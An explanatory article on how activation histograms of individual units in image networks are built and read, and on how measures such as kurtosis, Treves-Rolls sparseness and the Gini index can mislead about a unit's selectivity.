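# What the distribution of a neuron's activations over an image dataset shows about its selectivity

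## How a unit's activation histogram is made

An activation histogram shows how often one neuron in an artificial neural network takes values of different sizes over a collection of inputs, such as images for a vision network. To make one, someone runs the whole collection through the network, records the neuron's value for each image, and counts how many values fall in each range. Two shapes come up often in discussions of these charts. A neuron that responds moderately to nearly every image produces a hump. A neuron that is inactive on most images and responds strongly to a few produces a tall spike at zero with a long thin tail to the right. The tail is some evidence that the neuron has specialised in something, such as faces, but the shape also depends on choices made in constructing the chart, and some of those choices can turn one shape into the other.

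### Units, filters and layers

A network consists of layers, and each layer of many neurons, or units. In the simplest kind of layer a unit takes every value from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight of its own, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. This sum is the unit's pre-activation. A fixed function, the nonlinearity, converts the pre-activation into the activation, which the next layer takes as input. Training adjusts the weights and biases and leaves the nonlinearity alone. A very common nonlinearity is the ReLU (short for rectified linear unit, although it is a function and not a unit in the sense above). It keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero:

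ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a toy layer of three units without biases, whose inputs from the previous layer are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. One unit has the weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so its pre-activation is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which the ReLU leaves unchanged. Another has the weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its pre-activation is about −3.02 and its activation is zero. A pre-activation of −0.01 would also have given zero. The activation therefore shows whether a unit fired (had an activation above zero) and how strongly, but if the unit did not fire, it does not show how close the unit came to firing.

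This simple kind of layer needs too many weights to be practical for images. In a university lecture on convolutional networks, Desai and Li (2025) calculate that connecting every value of a 256 by 256 pixel colour image to every value of an output half as wide and half as high takes about 9.6 billion weights. A convolutional layer needs far fewer because each unit has one small set of weights, its filter, which the layer applies to every patch of the image in turn. A filter that covers 5 by 5 pixels in three colours has 75 weights, however large the image is. Each patch yields its own sum, so the unit outputs a grid of numbers, called its feature map, instead of a single number.

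In a convolutional layer, a unit is a whole channel, meaning one filter and the map it produces. Feucht and Bau mention that some researchers use "neuron" only for a single position in the map. *ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen, 2025) describes a layer's output for one image as a cube of numbers. Two axes of the cube give position and the third gives the channel, so the slice at one channel is one unit's feature map. An activation histogram collects the values in that slice for every image in the dataset.

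A unit in a deep layer receives its input through earlier layers, so it draws on a much larger part of the image than a unit in an early layer does. Hence properties that can be identified from a small patch, such as an edge or a colour, are called "low-level", while objects, faces and whole scenes are called "high-level". Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* compares a unit that responds to a high-contrast vertical line with one in a later layer that responds to a dog's ear. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) gathered the nine strongest activations of individual units on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found corners and combinations of edge and colour in the second layer, textures in the third, dog faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and entire objects in varying poses in the fifth.

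Deeper layers tend to respond to more complex features, but only loosely. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) compared the units of VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, against a long list of visual concepts. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, they found matches for 51 classes of object, 22 parts of objects, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier the figures were 28, 25, 9 and 8, so the number of object classes nearly doubled while the number of colours stayed the same. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) calls it "conventional wisdom" that deeper layers learn objects and earlier ones textures, and its own results broadly agree. A small classifier trained to find snakes in a layer's activations grew more accurate with depth, while one for a simple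 contrast between fine and coarse detail did well through much of the network and became less accurate only after the third layer. A unit in a deep layer may therefore not be a high-level unit, and its histogram is weak evidence about how high-level units behave.

### From images to counts

To make the histogram one needs a network whose weights no longer change, a unit, and a dataset of N images. Write a(x, p) for the unit's activation on image x at position p of its feature map. If the map has H rows and W columns, a complete record holds N × H × W numbers. One then cuts the range of values into bins with edges b₀, b₁, b₂ and so on, and for each bin counts the pairs of image and position for which

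bₖ ≤ a(x, p) < bₖ₊₁

Each count becomes the height of a bar. Dividing each count by the total turns it into a share, which makes histograms from datasets of different sizes comparable.

Units differ widely in the range of values they take, so the bin edges need to be chosen with care. In *Visual DNA*, Ramtoula, Gadd and colleagues (2023) recorded each unit's lowest and highest values over a large set of datasets, added a margin of 20%, rescaled this range to run from −1 to 1 and divided it into 1,000 equal bins. This suits their aim of comparing one unit across datasets. However, a single extreme value can squeeze all the ordinary ones into a few bins, and a response of 0.5 in one unit has no fixed relation to 0.5 in another.

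Ramtoula and colleagues described whole image datasets by storing the histogram of every unit in a network. For 70,000 photographs of faces and 9,984 units, the file took up 14.8 megabytes, compared with a calculated 1.1 terabytes for the activations themselves. They acknowledge that the histograms do not record where in the image a value arose or which units fired together. The histograms also do not record which images contributed to each bar, unless someone keeps a separate list.

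### Linear and logarithmic axes

A logarithmic vertical axis makes bins with few activations easier to see. For example, a histogram of a million activations might have a tallest bar that holds 400,000 of them and stands 10 centimetres high, and a bin far to the right that holds 40 very strong responses. On a linear axis, the bar for those 40 would be a hundredth of a millimetre high, too short to see. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps upward stand for equal multiplications (1, 10, 100, 1,000), so a bar's height follows the logarithm of its count. The logarithms of 400,000 and 40 are about 5.6 and 1.6, so if the axis starts at 1, the bar for the 40 strong responses would be nearly 3 centimetres high.

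*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) examines a unit that responds to curves of one orientation, number 379 in layer 3b of the image classifier InceptionV1. On a linear plot of the probability density of its activations, the strong activations were invisible, so the unit appeared to do almost nothing. Yet the images that activated it strongly were the ones that most reliably contained a curve of that orientation.

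A logarithmic count axis also helps to distinguish an exponential tail from a Gaussian one. If counts fall off exponentially, in proportion to e^(−a/s) for an activation a and some constant s, their logarithm falls by the same amount for every equal step in a, so the tail is a straight line. The logarithm of a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean μ and standard deviation σ contains the term −(a − μ)²/2σ², so its tail follows a parabola that gets steeper farther from the mean. The firing side of unit 379 followed a straight line, as an exponential tail would.

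The logarithmic plot, however, makes rare responses look far more common than they are, because a bin with 10 values stands a sixth as high as a bin with a million. The logarithm of an empty bin's count is also undefined. Drawing the histogram on both linear and logarithmic scales lets a reader judge both how rare the strong responses are and what form they take.

### Choices that change the shape

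Cammarata and colleagues plotted pre-activations, and recommend this for networks with ReLUs. Unit 379 has a mean pre-activation of about −200 and rises above zero in just 11% of cases. A histogram of its activations would put the other 89% in a single bar at zero, hiding most of what was a continuous distribution with a long right flank. A Gaussian pre-activation whose mean is 1.23 standard deviations below zero is also positive 11% of the time, so its activation histogram would have the same bar at zero, with only the right tail of the bell curve beside it. A spike at zero therefore shows that the unit's inputs seldom carry it over the threshold, but doesn't show the shape of the pre-activation distribution below zero.

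Some researchers drop the zeros before they analyse the rest. In *Why CNN Features Are not Gaussian*, Chapman and Farvardin (2024) fitted their standard curves to non-zero values only, so those fits describe how strongly units fire when they fire, not how often. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025), which examines features extracted from the vision network DINO, plots each feature's average activation when it fires against the number of times it fires. Two units can fire equally often but with very different average strengths, or the reverse.

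*Activation Atlas* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) notes that a convolutional network evaluates each unit hundreds of times per image, once for each overlapping patch. A histogram can include all these values, or only the largest or the mean for each image. Bau and colleagues used the first two options in the same paper. To mark the image regions that strongly activate a unit, they set a threshold that the unit exceeds at 1% of all positions across all images. To test whether a unit's activations could distinguish photographs of aeroplanes from others, they took its highest value in each photograph.

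The same unit can appear almost always silent in a histogram of its activations at all positions, yet active on most images in a histogram of its maximum per image. Suppose a unit fires at 1% of positions and its feature map measures 14 by 14, as in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 with the usual input size. If the 196 positions were independent, the chance that none of them fires on a given image would be 0.99 to the power 196, or about 14%, so the maximum would be above zero on the remaining 86% of images.

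One per cent is a plausible figure. Li, You and colleagues (2022) found in *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* that an average of 6.3% of values are above zero after the ReLUs of ViT-B16, a vision network that divides the image into patches. At that rate, if an image's 196 positions were independent, only about three images in a million would produce no response.

Activations at different positions in a real image are not independent, because neighbouring patches overlap and an object that excites the unit at one position usually extends over several more. Firing is therefore clustered, which leaves more images with no response. A unit that fires at 1% of 196 positions fires at 1.96 positions per image on average, so the share of images with any response equals 1.96 divided by the average number of firing positions in the images where the unit fires. If positions were independent, that average would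 be about 2.3 and the share would be 86%. If the unit typically fires at 10 positions together, the share is just under 20%, and if it fires at 49, a quarter of the map, the share is 4%. The share for a given unit has to be measured, since a 1% firing rate is consistent with any share from 1% of images upward.

After a ReLU no value is negative, so the mean over positions is above zero on exactly the same images as the maximum. But each of the 196 positions contributes only a 196th of its value to the mean, so a strong response in a small part of the image gives a mean close to zero, similar to that of a weak response spread over a large part. This makes the mean better suited to textures than to small objects.

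The last choice is the dataset, which can change the histogram's shape even when the unit stays the same. Aeroplanes account for two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, or about 0.2% of images if the classes are equally large. For their test, Bau and colleagues drew 1,000 aeroplane images and 1,000 others, which raises the share to 50%. A unit that responds to aeroplanes and little else has a thin tail on ImageNet and a large second hump on the test set. *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust* (Sun and colleagues, 2014) gives an example from a face-recognition network. It shows histograms of five randomly selected units over all the face images, and each unit is at or near zero for about half the images and has larger values for the rest. These units respond to faces, a very high-level feature, but they are active about half the time because the dataset contains only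 faces.

When few images in the dataset show a concept, they can also fill only a small part of a histogram's upper end. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) sampled images from the top 0.1%, 1% and 5% of a unit's activations. Units for colours and other low-level concepts still had matching images at 1% and 5%, but units for higher-level concepts tended not to. *CLIP-Dissect* attributes this to the dataset having few images of each higher-level concept. That must be at least part of the reason, because if one image in a thousand shows the concept, nine tenths of the top 1% will show something else even when the unit ranks every image of the concept above all others.

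### The common reading as three claims

The usual interpretation of these histograms runs together three statements that need separate evidence:

1. Low-level units have bell-shaped activation distributions.
2. High-level units have sparse ones, at or near zero for most inputs and large for a few.
3. A unit with a sparse distribution is a concept detector, meaning that its activation tells, with few misses and few false alarms, whether some nameable thing is present.

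Histograms alone can do much to settle the first two, provided that researchers report which values they plotted and over which images. Chapman and Farvardin offer some initial support. In ResNet-18, an image classifier with 18 layers, they saw remnants of a bell curve in the early layers, none from the third extracted layer onward, and a tail that grew longer with depth. They attribute the early bell curve to the colours of the input images. If they are right, it reflects the dataset as much as the units. They also compared early layers with deep ones, not units for edges with units for objects.

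The claim about concept detectors is different because it concerns how a unit's activation relates to what is in the image. A histogram of all values pooled together doesn't record image content, so a unit that fires strongly at a few unrelated things can produce the same spike and tail as a unit for faces. In *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, Le and colleagues (2011) took distinctive histograms as a sign that their network had learned "concept detectors". This inference was reasonable because they had picked the best unit for each concept beforehand and compared two histograms for each unit, one for images with the concept and one for random distractors. Both steps required labels, which a single pooled histogram doesn't use.

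## Measures of sparseness and of bell shape

A network can have thousands of units, so researchers usually reduce each histogram to one or two numbers to compare units or layers. Skewness and kurtosis measure how far the histogram departs from a bell curve. Firing frequency and the Treves-Rolls measure, which comes from neuroscience, measure how strongly the unit's response is concentrated on a few images. These properties are distinct, so the same bell curve can be extremely sparse or hardly sparse at all by the Treves-Rolls measure, depending on where its mean lies relative to zero.

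### The formulas

Let r₁, r₂, ..., rₙ be one unit's activations on n images, m their mean and s their standard deviation. (If the histogram includes every position of the feature map, n is the number of image-position pairs.) The firing frequency is the share of images on which the activation exceeds a threshold t:

f = (number of images with rᵢ > t) / n

After a ReLU, the natural threshold is t = 0. Cortical neurons often fire a little without any stimulus, so a researcher has to choose a threshold for them, and f depends on that choice.

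Skewness measures how lopsided the histogram is:

skewness = (1/n) Σ ((rᵢ − m) / s)³

Cubing preserves the sign of each deviation, so a long right tail makes the skewness positive, a long left tail makes it negative, and a symmetric histogram has a skewness of zero. Excess kurtosis uses the fourth power:

excess kurtosis = (1/n) Σ ((rᵢ − m) / s)⁴ − 3

An activation one standard deviation from the mean adds 1 to the sum of fourth powers, and an activation five standard deviations away adds 625, so a high average comes mostly from the tails. The average is 3 for a Gaussian, so subtracting 3 gives a Gaussian a value of zero.

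The Treves-Rolls measure divides the square of the mean by the mean of the squares:

a = m² / ((1/n) Σ rᵢ²)

If a unit responds with the same strength c on a share f of the images and is silent on the rest, the mean is fc and the mean square is fc², so a = f. This is why people often read a as the share of images to which a unit responds. *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*, which applies the measure to units of a model network, glosses lifetime sparseness as the proportion of stimuli for which a unit is active. That is exact only for all-or-nothing units. In general

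a = f × a₊

where a₊ is the same measure computed over the non-zero activations alone. A low a can therefore mean that the unit seldom fires, or that it fires often but with very uneven strength.

Since a is small for sparse units, William Vinje and Jack Gallant turned it round and rescaled it:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

The smallest possible value of a is 1/n, which occurs when a unit responds to only one image. The denominator of S makes S exactly 1 in that case. S is 0 when the unit responds equally to every image. With 50,000 images, the denominator is 0.99998, so S is practically 1 − a. Both measures are undefined for a unit that never fires, because calculating them would require dividing zero by zero.

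Because the mean square equals m² + s², a is also equal to 1 / (1 + (s/m)²). The measure therefore depends only on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean, which explains most of the odd behaviour described below.

### Lifetime and population sparseness

Each formula can be applied to one unit's responses to many images, which gives lifetime sparseness, or to many units' responses to one image, which gives population sparseness. *Comparison of IT Neural Response Statistics with Simulations* (Dong, Liu and Hu, 2017) arranges responses in a matrix with one row per image and one column per neuron, so lifetime sparseness is calculated from a column and population sparseness from a row. An activation histogram plots a single column, so it shows only lifetime sparseness.

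For firing frequency the two must agree on average. The average unit's share of images and the average image's share of units both equal the share of matrix entries above threshold. The agreement says little about how the entries are arranged, however. Take 100 units and 100 images:

- If each unit fires on one image of its own, a is 0.01 for every unit and for every image.
- If all the units fire equally on the same single image, a is still 0.01 for every unit, but for that image it is 1.
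- If one unit fires equally on all images and the others never fire, a is 0.01 for every image, but for the active unit it is 1.

Lehky, Tanaka and Sereno (2021), in *Pseudosparse neural coding in the visual system of primates*, call a population pseudosparse if its population sparseness is high but every image activates the same set of neurons. They simulated one such population and another in which each image activated a different random set, and both had the same population sparseness, an excess kurtosis of 1.705. In recordings from several areas of monkey cortex, they found that the population's responses to different images had average correlations from 0.59 to 0.98. High population sparseness is therefore poor evidence that individual neurons have sparse histograms.

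Measured sparseness per neuron and per image can differ widely. Dong and colleagues cite earlier recordings of 674 neurons responding to 806 images in the monkey's inferotemporal cortex (IT), a late visual area important for recognising objects. The mean excess kurtosis was 3.50 per neuron but 12.51 per image. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development* notes that for some codes the two kinds of sparseness hardly correlate. However, *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports that they were comparable in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area for vision, where about 0.5% of cells responded to a given image at more than half their maximum. But that figure is the frequency of responses above a high threshold, and such frequencies must have the same average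 per neuron and per image if they come from the same recordings.

The share of neurons that respond to anything is yet another quantity. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) compared the responses of monkeys' neurons when an image appeared on the screen with their responses when the animals moved their eyes freely over it. In the upper layers of V1, 57% of neurons responded significantly to the image's appearance and 86% to fixations during free viewing. Lifetime sparseness was also higher during free viewing, meaning that each neuron concentrated its response on fewer of the views.

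Both lifetime and population sparseness depend on how positions in the feature map are handled. In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) ran 79 images through a layer with 48 channels and feature maps of 28 by 56. For lifetime sparseness they pooled all images and positions for one channel, which gives 123,872 values. For population sparseness they pooled all channels and positions for one image, which gives 75,264. An image with one small object on a plain background can then have high population sparseness because the channels respond weakly at most positions, even if most channels respond strongly where the object is.

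### Four worked distributions

The table gives the measures for four idealised units, on the assumption that there are enough images for S to equal 1 − a.

| Activation distribution | Firing frequency | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | a | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 5, standard deviation 1 | nearly 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Exponential | 100% | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 on 2% of images, otherwise 0 | 2% | 6.9 | 45 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
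| Zero-mean Gaussian after a ReLU | 50% | 1.6 | 2.4 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

The Gaussian unit is broadly tuned. It responds to almost every image, and its responses vary little relative to their size. The mean square of its responses is 25 + 1 = 26, so a = 25/26.

For an exponential distribution, the mean square is twice the square of the mean, so a = 0.5 at any scale. Its skewness is 2, which some studies of cortical neurons use as a cut-off. Berkes, White and Fiser, in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, attribute the inconclusive evidence about sparse coding mostly to a lack of reference values for judging measured sparseness. The exponential is a reasonable candidate reference, since *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* cites recordings from V1 and IT in which spike counts were roughly exponential. By that reference, a cortical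 neuron with a = 0.5 would not be unusually sparse.

The unit that fires on 2% of images comes closest to the popular picture of a high-level unit. Its mean is 0.2 and its mean square is 2, so a = 0.04/2 = 0.02, the same as its firing frequency. None of the measures depends on how strongly the unit fires, so a unit that gave 0.1 or 1,000 instead of 10 on the same images would have the same row in the table.

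In the last row a unit's pre-activations form a perfect bell around zero. The ReLU replaces the lower half by zeros. If the standard deviation is 1 before the ReLU, the mean afterwards is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and the mean square is 1/2, so

a = (1/2π) / (1/2) = 1/π ≈ 0.32

The unit now looks fairly sparse, although its weighted inputs are neither sparse nor heavy-tailed. Lowering the bias moves the bell to the left and makes the unit look sparser. If the unit fires only 11% of the time, like the curve detector discussed earlier, a falls to about 0.06. Raising the bias far enough brings a close to 1, so the same bell can produce almost any value of a.

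Trained networks give some evidence of this effect. In *Deep Learning Predicts Correlation between a Functional Signature of Higher Visual Areas*, Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2017) measured sparseness in AlexNet, an early image classifier. They found some sparseness throughout, even though training did not explicitly reward sparse responses, and attributed it partly to the ReLU. Sparseness was much lower in a version they trained with a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, in place of the ReLU. Part of the drop probably comes from the measure itself, because a sigmoid turns a pre-activation of zero into an activation of 0.5, which lifts the typical response well above zero and so raises *a*.

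In the table, the rectified Gaussian is sparser than the exponential by *a* and by firing frequency, but the exponential has higher skewness and kurtosis. A researcher who calls one of them "sparser" therefore has to specify the measure. The rectified Gaussian unit is often silent, but its strong responses become rare as quickly as those in the tail of an ordinary Gaussian. The exponential unit always responds at least slightly and has a longer tail.

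### Where the measures fail

Adding a constant to every response changes a but not skewness or kurtosis, because subtracting the mean removes the constant. For example, if a unit's activations are exponentially distributed with mean 1, a is 0.5. Adding 4 to each activation raises the mean to 5 and leaves the standard deviation at 1, so a rises to 0.96, the same as for the Gaussian in the table. The skewness is still 2 and the excess kurtosis still 6. An a close to 1 therefore doesn't show that a distribution is bell-shaped. For the same reason, subtracting a cortical neuron's background firing rate before computing a can make the neuron look sparser without any change in how it responds to images.

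Negative values cause a worse problem. The formula is meant for responses that are zero or positive. A zero-mean Gaussian has m = 0 and hence a = 0, so an ordinary bell curve of pre-activations would count as maximally sparse. One remedy is to use absolute values, as Deng and colleagues do for two of their measures, which they compute both before and after the ReLU. With absolute values, the zero-mean Gaussian has a = 2/π, or about 0.64. But a strongly negative pre-activation then counts as a strong response, even though the ReLU passes zero to the next layer.

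Kurtosis has the opposite weakness, since it ignores direction. A unit that gives 10 on 1% of images, −10 on another 1% and 0 on the rest has an excess kurtosis of 47, nearly the same as the 45 of the one-sided unit in the table. A unit that is active on 98% of images and silent on 2% also has 45, though it is far from sparse. Kurtosis is therefore best used together with skewness, which separates these cases. Skewness is 0 for the two-sided unit, 6.9 for the unit that is rarely active and −6.9 for the unit that is rarely silent.

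Zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis don't establish a bell shape, even together. Suppose a unit gives 5 on two thirds of images, about 3.27 on a sixth and about 6.73 on the remaining sixth. Its histogram has three separate spikes, yet it has a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 1, zero skewness and zero excess kurtosis, and it matches the Gaussian in the table on every measure. Skewness or excess kurtosis far from zero can rule out a Gaussian, but confirming one also requires looking at the histogram.

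Because kurtosis uses the fourth power, a few images can also change it greatly. If the Gaussian unit responds to 10,000 images and one of them, perhaps a corrupted file, produces an activation of 25 instead of something near 5, excess kurtosis rises from 0 to about 14.6, whereas a stays at 0.96. For the same reason, kurtosis depends on the number of values. With n values, excess kurtosis cannot exceed n²/(n − 1) − 6, which is about 5 for ten values and 995 for a thousand. In V1, Lehky and colleagues found that population sparseness for striped patterns was 2.24 with 66 neurons and −0.72 with groups of 10. When they drew groups of 10 at random from the larger recordings, the difference largely disappeared. Small samples of neurons usually miss the tails of the distribution, and a lifetime measure computed from few images has the same problem.

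One can also measure the upper tail by itself. Dong and colleagues describe an index for this, which comes from fitting a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest 10% of a neuron's responses:

p(r) = (1/η) (1 + k(r − θ)/η)^(−1 − 1/k)

Here θ is the response at which the tail begins, η sets the scale and k is the index. The tail is exponential when k = 0, heavier when k is positive, and ends at a finite maximum when k is negative. The mean index for the 674 IT neurons was −0.43, so the typical tail was thinner than an exponential one. Their mean excess kurtosis of 3.50 suggests heavy tails, but kurtosis reflects the whole shape of the distribution and can be high without an especially heavy upper tail. The index does not solve the problem of small samples. In simulations, Dong and colleagues found that both kurtosis and the index varied a great deal under some conditions.

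### Comparisons of measures

The most systematic comparison is by Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. They tested 15 measures against six criteria, four of which come from the study of unequal wealth. Applied to a unit's activations, the criteria are:

- Robin Hood: moving some response from a strongly activating image to a weaker one, without reversing their order, lowers sparseness.
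- Scaling: multiplying all activations by the same positive number changes nothing.
- Rising Tide: adding a constant to all activations lowers sparseness.
- Cloning: including every image twice changes nothing.
- Bill Gates: once one activation is large enough, raising it further increases sparseness.
- Babies: adding images on which the unit is silent increases sparseness.

Only the Gini index, familiar from income statistics, met all six. To compute it one sorts the activations from smallest to largest, r₍₁₎ to r₍ₙ₎, and takes

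G = 1 − 2 Σ (r₍ₖ₎ / Σ rᵢ) × (n − k + ½)/n

This measure is 0 when all activations are equal and approaches 1 when a single image produces the whole response. For the four distributions in the table, it is 0.11, 0.50, 0.98 and 0.71, close to S in each case.

The closeness is expected, because 1 − a also satisfies the criteria. A Robin Hood transfer leaves the mean alone and lowers the mean square, so a rises. Adding a constant raises the mean but not the standard deviation, so a rises again. Scaling cancels out, and duplicating the dataset changes neither average. Extra silent images shrink the squared mean faster than the mean square, so a falls. Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure that meets Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates. They did not include 1 − a itself, but they included the Hoyer measure, which equals (1 − √a)/(1 − 1/√n) and so ranks units exactly as 1 − a does when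 n is fixed. The Hoyer measure failed only Cloning, because of its correction for n. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (2016) proves that a whole family of measures, including the Gini index, meets its criteria, so the criteria exclude poor measures but don't identify a single best one.

Counting zeros did badly in the comparison because it treats a tiny activation like a huge one and because noise can make every zero nonzero. Noise is less of a problem after a ReLU, where an inactive unit outputs exactly zero. Kurtosis failed the Robin Hood, Cloning and Babies criteria. Hurley and Rickard report that it satisfies Rising Tide, but their version doesn't subtract the mean. The usual version does, so it ignores an added constant and fails that criterion too. They also tested on-off data with a growing share of zeros and found that kurtosis stayed low for most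 of the range and rose sharply only near the sparse end. The usual version behaves similarly. For an on-off unit, its excess over the Gaussian is −2 when the unit fires on half the images, 0.25 at a fifth, 5 at a tenth and 995 at one in a thousand. A layer's average kurtosis can therefore depend mainly on its few most extreme units.

In practice, the choice of measure sometimes matters little. Zhuang and colleagues related sparseness to a preference for natural textures, and their results were qualitatively the same when they repeated the analysis with kurtosis, the frequency of not firing and population sparseness. But measures can disagree, as the exponential and the rectified Gaussian distributions show.

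### Which measure suits which question

To find out whether a unit's distribution is bell-shaped, one should compute the skewness and excess kurtosis of its pre-activations and also look at the histogram. Pre-activations are the right values to use because a ReLU sets negative values to zero, which cuts off part of the bell.

In a ReLU network, firing frequency f is the most direct measure of how often a unit responds; a can mislead here because uneven response strengths lower it. The measures a, S and the Gini index are all suitable for showing how concentrated the response is on a few images, provided that no values are negative and zero means no response. Reporting both f and a lets a reader find a₊ by dividing a by f, which shows how uneven the responses are among the images that made the unit fire.

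Kurtosis and tail indices are informative about the strongest responses, but both need many images and a check that the result doesn't depend on a handful of them. Comparisons between layers also require the same treatment of positions and the same nonlinearity.

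## Why a low-level response may or may not be bell-shaped

On photographs, the pre-activations of edge detectors, the most familiar low-level units, have a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails on both sides. People usually expect low-level units to have bell-shaped histograms because a pre-activation is a sum, and by the central limit theorem a sum of many small independent quantities has a nearly Gaussian distribution. Edge detectors differ largely because contrast varies from place to place and all the pixels under a filter share the local contrast, so the quantities being summed are not independent. Dividing each response by the local contrast makes the histogram nearly bell-shaped.

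### The central-limit argument

The argument has four premises:

1. The pre-activation is a sum with one term for each input.
2. The sum has many terms.
3. No single term accounts for much of the variance.
4. The terms are nearly independent of one another.

A unit's pre-activation is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, which only shifts the distribution. This is true in every layer, so the argument from summation gives no reason to expect bell-shaped distributions from early layers in particular. A unit in the first layer of VGG-16 adds up 27 terms (3 by 3 pixels in three colours), while a unit in the last convolutional layer adds up 4,608 (3 by 3 positions in 512 channels). If the number of terms alone determined the shape, bell-shaped distributions would be more typical of high-level units.

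How evenly the terms share the variance matters more than how many there are. For independent terms, let pᵢ be the share of the total variance that comes from term i, and kᵢ the excess kurtosis of that term. Then

excess kurtosis of the sum = Σ pᵢ² kᵢ

Suppose that pixel values are independent and each has a double exponential distribution, with an exponential tail on either side of zero and an excess kurtosis of 3. If a filter gives 75 pixel values weights of equal magnitude, its response has an excess kurtosis of 3/75 = 0.04, and the distribution is indistinguishable by eye from a bell curve. If the filter instead takes the difference between two pixels, the excess kurtosis is 3/2 = 1.5.

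Independence is the premise that fails badly, because neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually belong to the same surface. In *Statistics of Natural Images*, Ruderman and Bialek measured the effect in 70 photographs of woods in New Jersey. They took the logarithm of each pixel's brightness relative to a reference level for its image, then averaged these values over squares from 1 to 32 pixels wide. If the pixels were independent, averaging the 1,024 pixels in the largest square would cut the excess kurtosis to about a thousandth of its single-pixel value. Instead, the histograms for all the square sizes lay on top of one another once rescaled to the same spread, with straight tails on a logarithmic plot. Ruderman and Bialek call this a breakdown of the central limit theorem and infer that pixels are correlated over very long distances.

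Any weighted sum of jointly Gaussian pixels is Gaussian, however strongly the pixels are correlated. But correlation does reduce the number of effectively independent terms in the sum. If a square lies mostly on one tree trunk, its average brightness is roughly the brightness of the trunk, and averaging more pixels of the same trunk barely changes the shape of the distribution.

### Most directions through a dataset

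Another theorem explains bell-shaped distributions without requiring independent pixels. An image with q pixels is a point in q-dimensional space, and a filter of the same size defines a direction in that space. The filter's weighted sum is the image's projection onto that direction, times a constant. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit* that, under suitable conditions, most projections of high-dimensional data are approximately Gaussian, meaning that a direction drawn at random is very likely to give a bell-shaped distribution.

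Dümbgen and Zerial (2011), in *On Low-Dimensional Projections of High-Dimensional Distributions*, state the conditions for two data points x and y drawn independently from the same distribution. As q grows,

‖x‖²/q → 1 and x·y/q → 0

In words, the points must all be at nearly the same distance from the origin, and the directions to any two must be nearly at right angles. (The 1 only fixes the units.) Dümbgen and Zerial proved that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient.

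The theorem is easiest to understand if we treat one image as a fixed vector and draw the direction at random. In a space of many dimensions, the image's projection onto that direction is nearly Gaussian, with a variance proportional to the vector's squared length. If two images are nearly at right angles, their projections onto the same random direction are nearly independent. Therefore, if many such images have equal lengths, a histogram of their projections onto one direction resembles a large sample from a single Gaussian.

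If the lengths differ, each image's value comes from a Gaussian of its own width, and the histogram becomes a scale mixture, a blend of Gaussians with the same centre and different variances. Dümbgen and Zerial give an example in which almost every coordinate is zero and the number of non-zero coordinates per point follows a Poisson distribution. If that number averages one, 37% of the points have only zeros, so most projections have a spike at zero containing those points and an excess kurtosis of about 3. A unit with random weights can therefore have a sparse-looking histogram just because its inputs are sparse.

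These results describe the limit of many dimensions. *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit* (2008) gives versions of the theorem for a fixed number of points and dimensions. *A concentration theorem for projections* (2012) shows that data very far from Gaussian can have almost Gaussian projections, and that the effect is weaker for projections onto more dimensions. A single unit's histogram uses only one dimension, where the effect is strongest.

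Photographs fit the conditions poorly. Raw pixel values are never negative, so no two images are close to right angles until someone subtracts the average image. Even then, high-contrast images are longer vectors than low-contrast ones, and the variance is spread very unevenly over the dimensions. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, analysed six photographs of natural scenes and found that the strength of a pattern was roughly inversely proportional to its spatial frequency, the number of light-dark cycles across the picture. Each octave, or doubling of frequency, therefore held about the same energy. If this were true over the full range of a 256 by 256 image, the 8 components of the coarsest octave would carry as much variance as the 39,000 or so of the finest. Two images could then overlap much more than if the variance were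 spread evenly over all 65,536 dimensions.

The theorem is also a poor match for trained filters. Training selects their directions and may find exceptional ones, so the theorem applies better to a network with random weights.

In projection pursuit, statisticians search for low-dimensional views that reveal structure in data. They treat a non-Gaussian view as promising because most directions give a Gaussian one. Independent component analysis uses much the same rule, but assumes that the data are linear mixtures of independent signals. By the central limit theorem, a mixture is usually closer to Gaussian than the signals in it, so the least Gaussian directions are good candidates for the original signals. The rule has had some success with images. Schwartz, Sejnowski and Dayan note that linear filters optimised for sparseness or independence on natural images qualitatively match simple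 cells, the neurons in V1 that respond to edges and bars of particular orientations.

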